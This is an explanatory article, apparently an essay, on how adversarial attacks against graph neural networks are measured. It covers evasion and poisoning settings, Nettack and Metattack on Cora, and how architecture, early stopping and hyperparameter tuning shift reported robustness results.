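# Fair comparison of adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: architectures, early stopping and hyperparameters

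## How an attack on a graph neural network is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that classifies items in a graph, such as accounts in a social network or papers in a citation network, using each item's own features and those of the items linked to it. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph, usually a few links added or removed, that makes the model give wrong answers. Spammers and fraudsters could use such attacks because false links are easy to create. Since 2018 researchers have published many attacks and defences, and they test both by training a model, altering its graph and counting the errors. The count depends on the attack, but also on how the experimenter built and trained the model and which errors they decided to count.

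### Node classification on Cora

Cora is a citation graph and a standard test case. Its 2,708 nodes are scientific papers, its 5,429 links are citations, and each paper belongs to one of seven classes. Each paper also has a vector of 1,433 entries that records which words occur in it. The task is to infer the classes of most papers from the known classes of a few. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, and tested on 1,000 others.

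Training used the words and citations of every paper, including the test papers. Only the test labels were hidden. This transductive setting matters because an attacker who edits a test paper's citations also edits the training input.

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the usual model under attack. With two layers it is

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2},\qquad \tilde A=A+I.$$

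Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, whose entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives $\tilde A = A + I$, in which every node also has a link to itself. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde D_{uu}=\sum_v \tilde A_{uv}$ is the number of links at node $u$, including the self-link. $\hat A$ is $\tilde A$ rescaled by these link counts. $X$ holds one row of features per node. Training adjusts the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$, which maps the features to a hidden layer, and $W^{(1)}$, which maps the hidden layer to the classes. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each row into probabilities that sum to one. The entry $Z_{vc}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for node $v$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the sum of $-\ln Z_{vc}$ over the labelled nodes, where $c$ is each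 node's true class.

One layer replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix that all nodes share. Neighbour $v$ enters the sum for node $u$ with weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde D_{uu}\tilde D_{vv}}$. Suppose a paper has one citation link, to a paper with no other links, and an attacker links the first paper to an unrelated paper that also had one link. The unrelated paper then accounts for about 31% of the total weight in the sum, the same as the first paper's own vector. If the first paper had started with twenty such neighbours, the unrelated paper's share would be about 4%. Well-connected nodes are therefore harder to attack, so the choice of test nodes alone can change a result.

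A two-layer network's prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two links away, so an attacker can change the prediction without touching that node's features or its links, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) stress in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. Much of the network's accuracy also comes from the links. When Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, averaged over 100 random splits of Cora, a GCN classified 81.5% of test nodes correctly, against 58.2% for a neural network that used the words alone. But when Zügner and Günnemann changed 5% of the links in CiteSeer, another citation graph, a GCN trained on the altered graph did worse than a baseline with no access to the graph.

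### Threat settings

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the victim model, whose errors are measured, has finished training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph first and the victim trains on the changed version. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning fits the transductive setting better, because a transductive model has to train on whatever graph it receives. Poisoning is also the harder problem. The attacker wants the graph that does the most damage after training, but each candidate graph leads to different trained weights, so the attacker's optimisation contains the victim's training as an inner optimisation.

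Evasion and poisoning tests can give very different results for the same altered graph. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,810 papers. Weights trained on the clean graph lost hardly any accuracy on the altered one, so an evasion test would have shown the attack to be nearly harmless. Weights trained on the altered graph did badly, even when they were tested on the clean graph.

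A targeted attack is meant to make the network misclassify one chosen node, the target, and the experimenter repeats it for a set of targets. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy across the whole test set; the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) calls this "non-targeted". Targeted attacks are usually scored by the misclassification rate, the share of targets that the network misclassifies after the attack. The targets were all classified correctly beforehand, so this rate starts at zero. Zügner and Günnemann also use "misclassification rate" for one minus the accuracy on all unlabelled nodes. "Test error" is a less confusing name for this second measure, which does not start at zero. In their experiments on Cora-ML, a GCN had a test error of 16.6% on the clean graph and 24.5% after their strongest attack had changed 5% of the links. Test error therefore can't be meaningfully compared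 with the misclassification rate of a targeted attack.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes three types of attacker by what they know. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. A grey-box attacker has the training data and its labels but not the model, so it trains a substitute, called the surrogate model, and chooses changes that would fool the surrogate. Most of the comparisons on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are grey-box, so each experiment has two trained models, each with its own settings.

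The budget $\Delta$ caps the number of changes:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta,$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the features and links after the attack. Adding a link, deleting a link and flipping one binary feature each cost 1. In targeted work the budget applies afresh to every target, and in global work it is normally a share of all links. Some attacks accept further limits. Zügner and colleagues, for instance, rejected any change that would noticeably shift the distribution of link counts across the graph.

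How close a node is to being misclassified is its classification margin,

$$M_v=g(v)_{y}-\max_{c\neq y}g(v)_c,$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $y$ is the true class. For a GCN the score can be the probability $Z_{vc}$. A paper with probability 0.55 for its true class and 0.30 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.25, and an attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. The misclassification rate keeps only the sign: a target at −0.01 and a target at −0.90 both count as one error.

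### The attacks

Nettack, from Zügner and colleagues, is a targeted attack. It scores every permitted change by its effect on the target's margin in the surrogate, applies the best one, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Its surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW)$, so the two weight matrices merge into one and the exact effect of a single change is quick to compute. Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann, is a global poisoning attack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, differentiates the attacker's loss through the surrogate's whole training run, and flips one link at a time.

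The other five attacks also use a surrogate and differ mainly in how they search. FGA, the fast gradient attack, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix to choose which links to flip. PGD, projected gradient descent, optimises fractional link values within the budget, then samples whole links from the result. PR-BCD, projected randomised block coordinate descent, does much the same on one random block of possible links at a time, so it can run on large graphs. SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target. GOttack uses the same kind of search as Nettack but considers only links selected by the structural role of their nodes.

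The narrower searches are much faster. In tests by Ngo and colleagues on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, Nettack took 424 seconds to attack 50 targets with a budget of one, while GOttack took 154 seconds and SGA took 18. Their benchmark covers only targeted attacks, so they ran all of these attacks except Metattack.

### From split to count

One result from that benchmark, for Nettack attacking a GCN on Cora with a budget of one link, illustrates a full measurement. The experimenter makes at least one choice at every step.

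1. **Split the nodes.** Ngo and colleagues assign 10% of the nodes to training, 10% to validation and 80% to testing, at random, five times over. They have already chosen a version of the dataset, the proportions and the number of splits. They could also have reused a published split.

2. **Fix the victim.** Someone has to settle the architecture, the number of layers, the hidden size, the learning rate and the other hyperparameters. Here the authors train every configuration in a grid on the clean graph and keep the one that does best on the validation nodes. Other papers take one configuration as given.

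3. **Train it on the clean graph.** Training starts from random weights and stops when the validation measure has not improved for a set number of epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training nodes. The choices are the random seed, the validation measure, the patience (how many epochs to wait) and the upper limit on epochs. The authors train three times per split.

4. **Pick the targets.** They take 50 test nodes that the trained victim classifies correctly. How many to take, and of what kind, is open. So is the question of whose predictions decide what "correctly" means. Zügner and colleagues went by the surrogate's predictions, and the GCN they then attacked got only 90% of its Cora-ML targets right on the clean graph. About a tenth of the targets would have counted as errors with no attack at all.

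5. **Run the attack.** The attacker trains the surrogate and returns one altered graph for one target. The experimenter chooses the surrogate's architecture and settings, the budget, whether features may change as well as links, and any limit on conspicuous changes.

6. **Score evasion.** The trained victim, its weights untouched, receives the altered graph. If its prediction for the target is now wrong, the score is 1, otherwise 0.

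7. **Score poisoning.** A new victim trains from scratch on the altered graph, and the same rule gives the score. The experimenter decides whether to tune the hyperparameters again on the altered graph (Ngo and colleagues keep those chosen on the clean one) and how many retrained models to average over. Zügner and colleagues averaged over ten. Retraining has a side effect, too: unless the new victim starts from the same random weights, a target with a thin margin can flip by chance.

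8. **Restore the graph and repeat.** The next target starts from the clean graph again.

With $K$ splits, $R$ training runs per split and $T$ targets per run, the final figure is

$$\text{misclassification rate}=\frac{1}{K\,R\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s^{\,i}_{t,r},$$

where $s^{\,i}_{t,r}$ is the score for target $t$ in run $r$ on split $i$. (The pseudocode in the benchmark gives a 1 to a correct prediction, the reverse of the paper's own description and of its results.) Five splits, three runs and 50 targets make 750 scores. Nettack's evasion rate was 29.60%, or 222 errors, and its poisoning rate was 33.47%, or 251. The evasion figure needs 15 trained victims; the poisoning figure, with one retraining for every target, needs 750 more.

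For a global attack, experimenters don't choose target nodes. Each attack produces one altered graph, and its effect is measured by the victim's errors over the whole test set. Experimenters still have to choose the split, the victim, how to train it, and the surrogate.

Zügner and colleagues reported in 2018 that a GCN misclassified 99% of the targets on Cora-ML after poisoning by Nettack. Ngo and colleagues found an error rate of 33.47% on Cora for the same attack on the same kind of model. Both groups used a 10/10/80% split, so the proportions don't explain the gap. The budget must explain a good part of it, because the older experiment allowed as many changes as the target had links, plus two, and allowed changes to words as well, whereas the newer one allowed a single link. But with a budget of five links, the attacks in the newer benchmark still reached only about 70% on Cora, and the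 average Cora paper, with four links, would have had a budget of six under the older rule. The graphs also differ, as do the targets, the rule for deciding whether a target was classified correctly before the attack, and the way each group arrived at the victim model's hyperparameters. Shchur and colleagues had the same difficulty with ordinary accuracy, because they could not tell whether a new model did better because of its architecture or because its training was better tuned. When two papers report different results for an attack, there are more settings that could have caused the difference.

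## The usual settings and what holding them fixed achieves

Differences in training can explain a gap between two published results, so the obvious precaution is to train every victim model the same way. A common setup for the GCN is two layers, 16 hidden units, a dropout rate of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0005 and at most 200 epochs. These values all appear in the paper by Kipf and Welling, who chose them for ordinary classification without attacks.

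### Where the values come from

The hidden units are the columns of $W^{(0)}$, so on Cora the first layer compresses 1,433 word entries into 16 numbers. Dropout sets a random share of each layer's inputs to zero at every training step, which discourages the network from relying on a few words. The learning rate scales each update of the weights. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty on large weights to the cross-entropy:

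$$\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\left(W^{(0)}_{ij}\right)^2,\qquad \lambda=0.0005.$$

Kipf and Welling penalise only the first layer. A paper that gives just the value of $\lambda$ leaves open which layers it applies to.

Kipf and Welling tuned the dropout rate, the L2 penalty and the number of hidden units on Cora, using 500 labelled validation papers, and reused the results for CiteSeer and PubMed. They report no search over the learning rate or the epoch limit. In a separate experiment with up to ten layers, two or three layers worked best. For NELL, a knowledge graph of 65,755 nodes with one labelled example per class, they switched to 64 hidden units, a dropout rate of 0.1 and an L2 penalty of 0.00001.

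The standard settings were tuned on one graph, and they produce quite different models on others. A GCN with 16 hidden units has 23,040 weights on Cora, 59,344 on CiteSeer and 8,048 on PubMed, not counting bias terms, because the size of the first weight matrix, $W^{(0)}$, depends on the size of the vocabulary. Kipf and Welling trained these models on 140, 120 and 60 labelled papers respectively.

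Many attack papers then switched to a 10/10/80% split, which gives PubMed about 1,970 training nodes, roughly 33 times the original 60. Dropout and weight decay are meant to stop a network from memorising a small training set, so there is little reason to expect the values that work best with 60 labels to also work best with 1,970.

### What attack and defence papers report

Zügner and colleagues explicitly followed Kipf and Welling in using a GCN with one hidden layer. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, kept nearly all the original settings. GNNGuard is a defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes and removes the most suspicious links. Zhang and Zitnik added it to five architectures. The table compares their settings with the originals and with those of the GCN that Shchur and colleagues found through a search.

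| Source | Layers | Hidden units | Dropout | Learning rate | L2 penalty | Epoch limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kipf and Welling, citation graphs | 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 200 |
| Kipf and Welling, NELL | 2 | 64 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 200 |
| Zhang and Zitnik | 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.01 | not stated | 200 |
| Shchur and colleagues, tuned GCN | 2 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100,000 |

Zhang and Zitnik refer readers to the Nettack paper for settings they don't list, such as the L2 penalty. In their notation, 16 is the size of the second layer's output, but Cora has seven classes, so it probably means the size of the hidden layer. They took their attacks and rival defences from DeepRobust, a shared software library. Settings also pass from paper to paper through shared code, since anyone who leaves an option alone gets the library's default.

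Papers that introduce attacks often say less about how they chose their victim's settings. Ngo and colleagues went through the original evaluations of the attacks in their benchmark and recorded what they could establish:

| Attack | Victims | Victim's hyperparameters | Splits and repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | GCN and others | fixed; unclear whether the authors selected them | mean over five initialisations or splits; splits unpublished |
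| FGA | several, including GCN | unclear whether selected | unclear whether the averages cover different splits |
| SGA | several, including GCN and GraphSAGE | unclear whether selected | unclear |
| PGD | one GCN | unclear whether fixed or selected per split | five random splits, unpublished |
| PR-BCD | several models that run on large graphs | fixed for all splits | three random splits |
| GOttack (2025) | GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and four defences | fixed | no variation of the split |

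One entry differs from their account, in which the GCN is the only victim in the Nettack evaluation, because Zügner and colleagues also tested whether the attack worked on Column Network, another graph model, and on DeepWalk, which learns node representations without labels. The omissions matter more, because without knowing whether the victim was tuned, a reader can't tell whether a high misclassification rate reflects a strong attack or a badly trained victim.

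### Why experimenters fix settings

Write the measured error as $E(a,m,\theta,s)$, where $a$ is the attack, $m$ the victim's architecture, $\theta$ its hyperparameters and $s$ the split. To compare two attacks, an experimenter computes

$$E(a_1,m,\theta,s)-E(a_2,m,\theta,s).$$

Only the attack differs between the two terms, so any difference in error is due to the attack. In an evasion test, the experimenter can run both attacks against the same trained weights, which makes the control very tight. In a poisoning test, training on each altered graph produces different weights, so the experimenter can hold only the training recipe constant and averages over several runs to reduce the effect of random initialisation.

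This argument holds for any $\theta$, including a poor one, but it gives the difference between the attacks only at that $\theta$. Suppose one attack beats another by five points when the victim's dropout rate is 0.5 and loses by three when the rate is 0.8. Both comparisons are sound, but neither establishes which attack is stronger in general. Fixing the recipe removes one source of confusion but doesn't show how far the result depends on the recipe.

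Fixing settings also saves computation. Model selection took up 354,501 of the 453,461 training runs in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. Copied settings also make new results easier to compare with old ones. Shchur and colleagues attribute the habit partly to this, saying that authors replicate earlier experimental settings because they see them as standard. But the copying is seldom exact. Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024) point out in *Graph as a Feature* that small variations occur even when authors try to follow earlier recommendations, and that these make it hard to separate progress in architecture from changes in the experiment.

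Fixed values are harder to justify when comparing defences, because the model changes and $\theta$ may suit one model better than another. Zhang and Zitnik attacked 40 target nodes on Cora with Nettack, allowing as many changes as each target had links. After poisoning, accuracy on those targets was 25.0% for an undefended GCN, 21.5% for the defence RobustGCN, 47.5% for GNN-SVD, 52.5% for GNN-Jaccard and 70.5% for GNNGuard. They suggest that RobustGCN failed because its Gaussian layer, which represents each node as a distribution, can't absorb so many false links around one node. That may be right, but unsuitable settings could produce the same low figure, and they report no search that would rule them out. The choice of settings is less likely to explain GNNGuard's lead on Cora, since it was also the most effective defence on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed when Ngo and colleagues tuned all the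 defences they tested. In their tests on two graphs of Wikipedia pages, where linked pages often belong to different classes, another defence, RUNG, did best.

### Three meanings of shared hyperparameters

Papers that claim to use "the same hyperparameters" or "the same tuning" for all models can mean several different things. It helps to write the choice of settings for model $m$ as

$$\theta_m^*=\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta_m}V(m,\theta),$$

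where $\Theta_m$ is the set of configurations the experimenter tries and $V$ is the score used to choose among them, usually accuracy on the validation nodes.

With *the same values*, every model gets the same $\theta$ and there is no search. Attack papers that fix the victim usually do this. It cannot cover settings that only one model has. For example, GNNGuard removes links whose learned score falls below a threshold, set to 0.5 in the original paper, and an ordinary GCN has no such threshold. Somebody has to choose that value separately, so the new method may get tuning that its rivals don't.

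With *the same search*, the models may end up with different values, but the experimenter looks for them over the same ranges and with the same effort. Equal ranges can require unequal effort. If one model has an extra hyperparameter with seven possible values, its full grid is seven times as large, and cutting the grid back to the original number of trials means searching it more thinly. Ngo and colleagues, whose grids follow the original publications, tuned every model but with unequal effort, trying 2,187 configurations for the GCN, 4,374 for the defence GRAND, 48 for GNNGuard and six for GCN-Jaccard.

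*The same selection rule* means that $V$ is the same measure for every model, computed on the same nodes of the same clean or attacked graph. The rule must also specify whether settings are chosen once for all datasets, once per dataset or once per split. Kipf and Welling broke it to their own disadvantage. They tuned the GCN on Cora alone, but tuned ICA, an older method that classifies nodes iteratively from their neighbours' labels, separately on each dataset. The GCN still won on all three citation graphs, although on CiteSeer the margin was only 70.3% to 69.1%. Tuning a new defence on each dataset while leaving the baselines at their defaults creates the opposite bias and makes a win much weaker evidence.

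### How one value can favour one model

A model with a single weight shows how identical values can produce a misleading result. Take a node with ten neighbours, each with a feature of 0.1. One model adds the neighbours' features and gets $x=1$. The other averages them and gets $x=0.1$. Each predicts $wx$, the right answer is 1, and a prediction above 0.5 counts as correct. Both models train by minimising

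$$(1-wx)^2+\lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w=x/(x^2+\lambda)$, so the prediction on the clean graph is $x^2/(x^2+\lambda)$. An attacker then links the node to an eleventh neighbour whose feature is −0.3. The sum falls to 0.7 and the average to $0.7/11\approx0.064$, but the weights don't change.

| Model | L2 penalty $\lambda$ | Weight $w$ | Clean prediction | After the attack |
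|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.001 | 9.09 | 0.91 | 0.58 |

With the shared penalty of 0.1, the summing model is right before and after the attack and the averaging model is wrong both times. The averaging model fails because its smaller input requires a larger weight, which the penalty prevents it from learning. With a penalty a hundred times smaller, it makes the same clean prediction as the summing model and is still right after the attack. Accuracy after the attack is therefore not enough to conclude that summing makes a model robust. The remaining gap between 0.64 and 0.58 does come from the architecture, because the extra neighbour makes the averaging model divide by eleven instead of ten.

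Full-sized networks are less predictable, but their best settings can differ just as much. Shchur and colleagues found that the best L2 penalty was 0.001 for the GCN and 0.1 for the averaging version of GraphSAGE. The best learning rates were 0.01 and 0.001, respectively.

### Equal tuning and the return of the GCN

The case for equal tuning in node classification goes back to that 2018 study. By then, several architectures had been presented as improvements on the GCN. MoNet learns flexible filters for combining neighbours' features. GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GraphSAGE can combine neighbours' features in several ways, three of which the study tested. Their original training setups differed widely, with epoch limits from 10 to 100,000.

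Shchur and colleagues kept each architecture as published, including the position of its dropout and L2 penalty, and trained them all with the same optimiser, weight initialisation and stopping rule. They searched four hidden sizes, five learning rates, seven dropout rates and seven L2 penalties, which makes 980 combinations for a GCN. GAT has a second dropout rate, which raises its full grid to 6,860. They also capped the number of trainable weights so that no model could outperform the others through size alone.

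They then tested each model on eight datasets, using 100 random splits per dataset and 20 initialisations per split, for 2,000 runs per model and dataset. Every split had 20 training nodes and 30 validation nodes per class, and the remaining nodes formed the test set. To combine the datasets, they set the best model's accuracy on each split to 100%, expressed the others relative to it, and averaged the results. The GCN came first with 99.4%, followed by MoNet with 99.0%, the averaging GraphSAGE with 98.3% and GAT with 95.9%.

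The GCN did best overall because its accuracy was consistently good across datasets. It had the highest mean accuracy on only two of the eight, CiteSeer and an enlarged version of Cora. On ordinary Cora, GAT was slightly ahead, at 81.8% to 81.5%. But GAT reached only 51.9% on the enlarged Cora, against the GCN's 62.2%, and 138 of its 2,000 runs on a graph of Amazon photography products ended below 40% accuracy. On most datasets the leading models were within a percentage point of one another, so the study is better evidence against the claim that the newer architectures are superior than for the claim that the GCN is.

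Shchur and colleagues did many runs, but their tuning was less thorough. They picked each model's configuration by its mean accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer, without saying whether this was validation or test accuracy, and used it on all eight datasets. Kipf and Welling had similarly reused settings chosen on Cora. The GCN's chosen hidden size, learning rate and dropout rate were also the largest values searched, so a wider search might have found better ones. Shchur and colleagues also did not rerun the models under the original training procedures on the same splits, so their results can't show how much of any earlier improvement was due to tuning.

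They also measured accuracy only on clean graphs, which may be a poor guide to the settings that matter under attack. On the standard split of Cora, their GCN with 64 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.8 reached 81.9%. Kipf and Welling had reported 81.5% with 16 units and a dropout rate of 0.5. This difference in clean accuracy is almost no reason to prefer one network over the other, but the two could react differently to an altered graph.

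Even with equal tuning, results depend on how the data is split. Most papers used a single split of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, which Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced and which is called the Planetoid split after their method. Shchur and colleagues ran four models on that split and on one other random split with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

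| Model | Cora, standard | Cora, other | CiteSeer, standard | CiteSeer, other | PubMed, standard | PubMed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| GraphSAGE (max) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

GAT leads on Cora and CiteSeer with the standard split, but the GCN leads on both with the other split. On PubMed, the GCN drops from first place to joint last and loses 9.5 points of accuracy, while the largest gap between any two models on either split is 2.4 points. A researcher who used only one split could have reported either ranking in good faith, even after tuning every model carefully.

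Errica, Podda, Bacciu and Micheli made a similar case in 2020 for graph classification, where the model assigns a class to a whole graph, such as a molecule, instead of to each node. Ngo and colleagues describe the 2020 framework as separating model selection from risk assessment. The experimenter chooses a configuration by validation performance alone, estimates the chosen model's performance on test data, and averages over several splits.

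The separation matters because the highest of many validation scores is usually above that configuration's true accuracy. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their validation scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average, and the best of five about 82.3%. A model that gets more trials therefore looks better on the validation nodes even if tuning has achieved nothing, and only a test on nodes that played no part in the choice can show this. Errica also co-wrote the 2026 benchmark, which applies the same separation to victims and surrogates under attack.

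## How depth, width, regularisation and initialisation change measured robustness

Two networks with the same clean accuracy may withstand different numbers of false links before they give a wrong answer. Changing a training setting can lower the misclassification rate under attack by raising that number, or by making the attacker's search for harmful links less effective while the number stays the same.

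### How many false links a node can absorb

Take a one-layer model that averages a node's own input with those of its neighbours. Suppose each original input contributes +1 to the classification margin and each false neighbour contributes −3. With $n$ original inputs and $k$ false neighbours, the margin is

$$\frac{n-3k}{n+k}.$$

A node with three neighbours has four original inputs. One false link lowers its margin from 1 to 0.2, and a second lowers it to −0.33, which flips the prediction. A node with 20 neighbours has 21 original inputs. Seven false links lower its margin to exactly zero, and an eighth flips the prediction.

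If the contributions are $+a$ and $-b$ instead, the prediction flips once $k>na/b$. The graph determines $n$, while training determines $a$ and $b$. A setting that halved $b$ to 1.5 would raise the number of links needed from 2 to 3 for the small node and from 8 to 15 for the large one. A setting that doubled both $a$ and $b$ would leave these numbers unchanged.

A GCN weights a node's neighbours by their link counts, but it is open to the same attack. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) replaced the weighted sum with a "Soft Median", which gives less weight to neighbours that lie far from the median. This changes the architecture, whereas ordinary training settings can only affect $a$ and $b$, or which nodes count as inputs.

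### Number of layers

Each extra layer makes a prediction depend on nodes one link further away. If every node had four links and no two neighbourhoods overlapped, a prediction would depend on 17 nodes in a two-layer network, 53 in a three-layer network and 161 in a four-layer one. An attacker can therefore change a deeper network's prediction from more places.

This example of an indirect route uses a model that averages twice. The target has three neighbours, each with three links, and all the original inputs are +1. The attacker has a false node with three neighbours, and all four have inputs of −3.

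- **Direct link.** The attacker links the false node to the target. After one layer, the target's value falls from 1 to 0.2 and the false node's value rises from −3 to −2.2, because it now averages in the target. The next layer averages 0.2, −2.2 and the three true neighbours' values of 1, which gives the target a margin of 0.2.
- **Indirect link.** The attacker links the false node to one of the target's neighbours. That neighbour's value falls to 0.2 after one layer. The next layer averages it with three values of 1, which gives the target a margin of 0.8.

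The indirect link does a quarter of the damage. Further false links to the same neighbour could never flip the target, because the neighbour's value can't fall below −3, so the target's margin would stay above zero. To flip it, the attacker would have to go through several neighbours. In a global attack, though, a false link to a well-connected node lowers the margins of all its neighbours.

Depth thus gives the attacker more routes but dilutes the effect of each, and we can't tell from the arithmetic alone which matters more. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained GCNs with two, three and four layers on graphs in which Metattack had changed 5% of the links. When they used 10% of Cora's nodes for training at every depth, accuracy rose from two layers to three, then fell at four. When they gave the deeper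 networks more training nodes, accuracy rose with depth on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and a graph of Amazon photography products.

Wu and colleagues conclude that deeper networks tend to be more robust if they have enough data. Their evidence is weak, because depth and data increased together, and more data also helped on Cora when depth stayed the same. They used a dropout rate of 0.5 and 200 epochs throughout, which may not suit a four-layer network. They also compared accuracy after the attack, so a network could seem more robust only because it was more accurate before the attack.

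They also computed harmful changes on a GCN of one depth and used them against GCNs of other depths. Changes computed on a shallower network damaged a deeper one more than changes computed on the deeper network itself. A four-layer GCN would therefore look more robust under an attack computed on it than under one computed on a two-layer GCN. If an experimenter computes a separate attack for each depth, part of any advantage for the deeper network may come from a weaker attack.

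Two to four layers is also a narrow range. *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* (2026) notes that GCNs typically have that many, while its own design, built to stay stable at greater depth, uses 15 layers on Cora after tuning. Results for shallow GCNs may therefore not carry over to newer architectures, although this difference in depth is not itself evidence about robustness.

### Hidden size and dropout

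The argument that hidden size and dropout affect robustness is based on how they work, without direct evidence from an experiment that varies one of them alone under attack. Common experimental designs don't isolate their effects. *GJDNet* (2026), which introduces a defence and compares it with nine other models, trains every method with Kipf and Welling's depth, dropout rate, learning rate, weight decay and epoch limit. Ngo and colleagues vary the settings, using two to four layers, 32 to 128 hidden units and dropout rates from 0.5 to 0.7 for the GCN, but they tune them jointly.

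A larger hidden layer can combine words in more ways. It might learn several independent signs of a class, so that a false neighbour with a few misleading words does less harm. But it can also memorise peculiarities of the training nodes, which would give some words too much weight. The ratio $b/a$ in the averaging example could therefore rise or fall.

Tuning for clean accuracy doesn't determine the width either. The two variants of the model in *Stability-Shaped Deep Graph Learning* had tuned widths of 512 and 64 on CiteSeer, with the same dropout rate. If a search on clean data can select such different widths, a benchmark that tunes its victim models may end up with quite different networks for reasons unrelated to attacks.

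If dropout makes the network rely on many words, a false neighbour that carries only a few of them should have less influence. But standard dropout removes features and leaves every link in place, so it trains the network on missing words but not on false neighbours.

Dropout also interacts with width. Kipf and Welling's GCN has 16 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5, so an average of eight units are active at each training step. Shchur and colleagues' tuned GCN has 64 hidden units and a rate of 0.8, so about 13 are active. It has four times as many hidden units but only about 1.6 times as many active ones during training.

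### Weight decay and the scale of the weights

Weight decay can change which words the network relies on, and so the ratio $b/a$, but it also changes the overall scale of the scores, which has no effect on the predictions. Consider a linear GCN with no bias terms, like Nettack's surrogate. For node $v$ with true class $y$ and one rival class $c$, the margin before softmax is

$$m_v(A)=\left(\hat A^2X\right)_v\,(w_y-w_c),$$

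where $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the columns of $W$ for the two classes. Multiply all the weights by a positive number $\alpha$, and the margin becomes $\alpha\,m_v(A)$ on the clean graph and on every altered graph. Its sign never changes, so the smallest number of edge changes that makes it negative stays the same.

ReLU doesn't alter this conclusion, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Multiplying both weight matrices of a two-layer GCN by $\alpha$ multiplies every score by $\alpha^2$ and leaves every prediction unchanged. If the network has bias terms, this holds only if they are rescaled to match.

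The attack, however, may depend on the scale. Many attacks choose links by the gradient of the cross-entropy, which with two classes is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{ij}}\ln\left(1+e^{-\alpha m}\right)=-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{\alpha m}}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

For a node with a margin of 2, the factor multiplying $\partial m/\partial A_{ij}$ has a size of 0.12 when $\alpha=1$ and about $2\times10^{-8}$ when $\alpha=10$. In an attack on this node alone, the factor is the same for every candidate link, so it doesn't change their ranking unless the computer rounds the gradients to zero. The attack then can't use the gradients to choose between links.

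A global attack has problems much sooner because it sums the gradients of many nodes. Suppose three nodes have margins of 0.5, 3 and −2, and one link could shift any of these margins by the same amount. The table shows each node's share of the total gradient.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Correct, margin 0.5 | Correct, margin 3 | Already wrong, margin −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| 1 | 29% | 4% | 67% |
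| 5 | 7% | 0% | 93% |

As the weights grow, the attack concentrates on a node that the model already gets wrong, where it can't add an error. The same edge changes would still flip the other two nodes, but the attack becomes less likely to find those changes. A model with weaker weight decay could therefore score better in a robustness test without being any harder to fool. This is again only a mechanism, and measuring the size of its effect in a trained GNN would require a test that varies weight decay alone.

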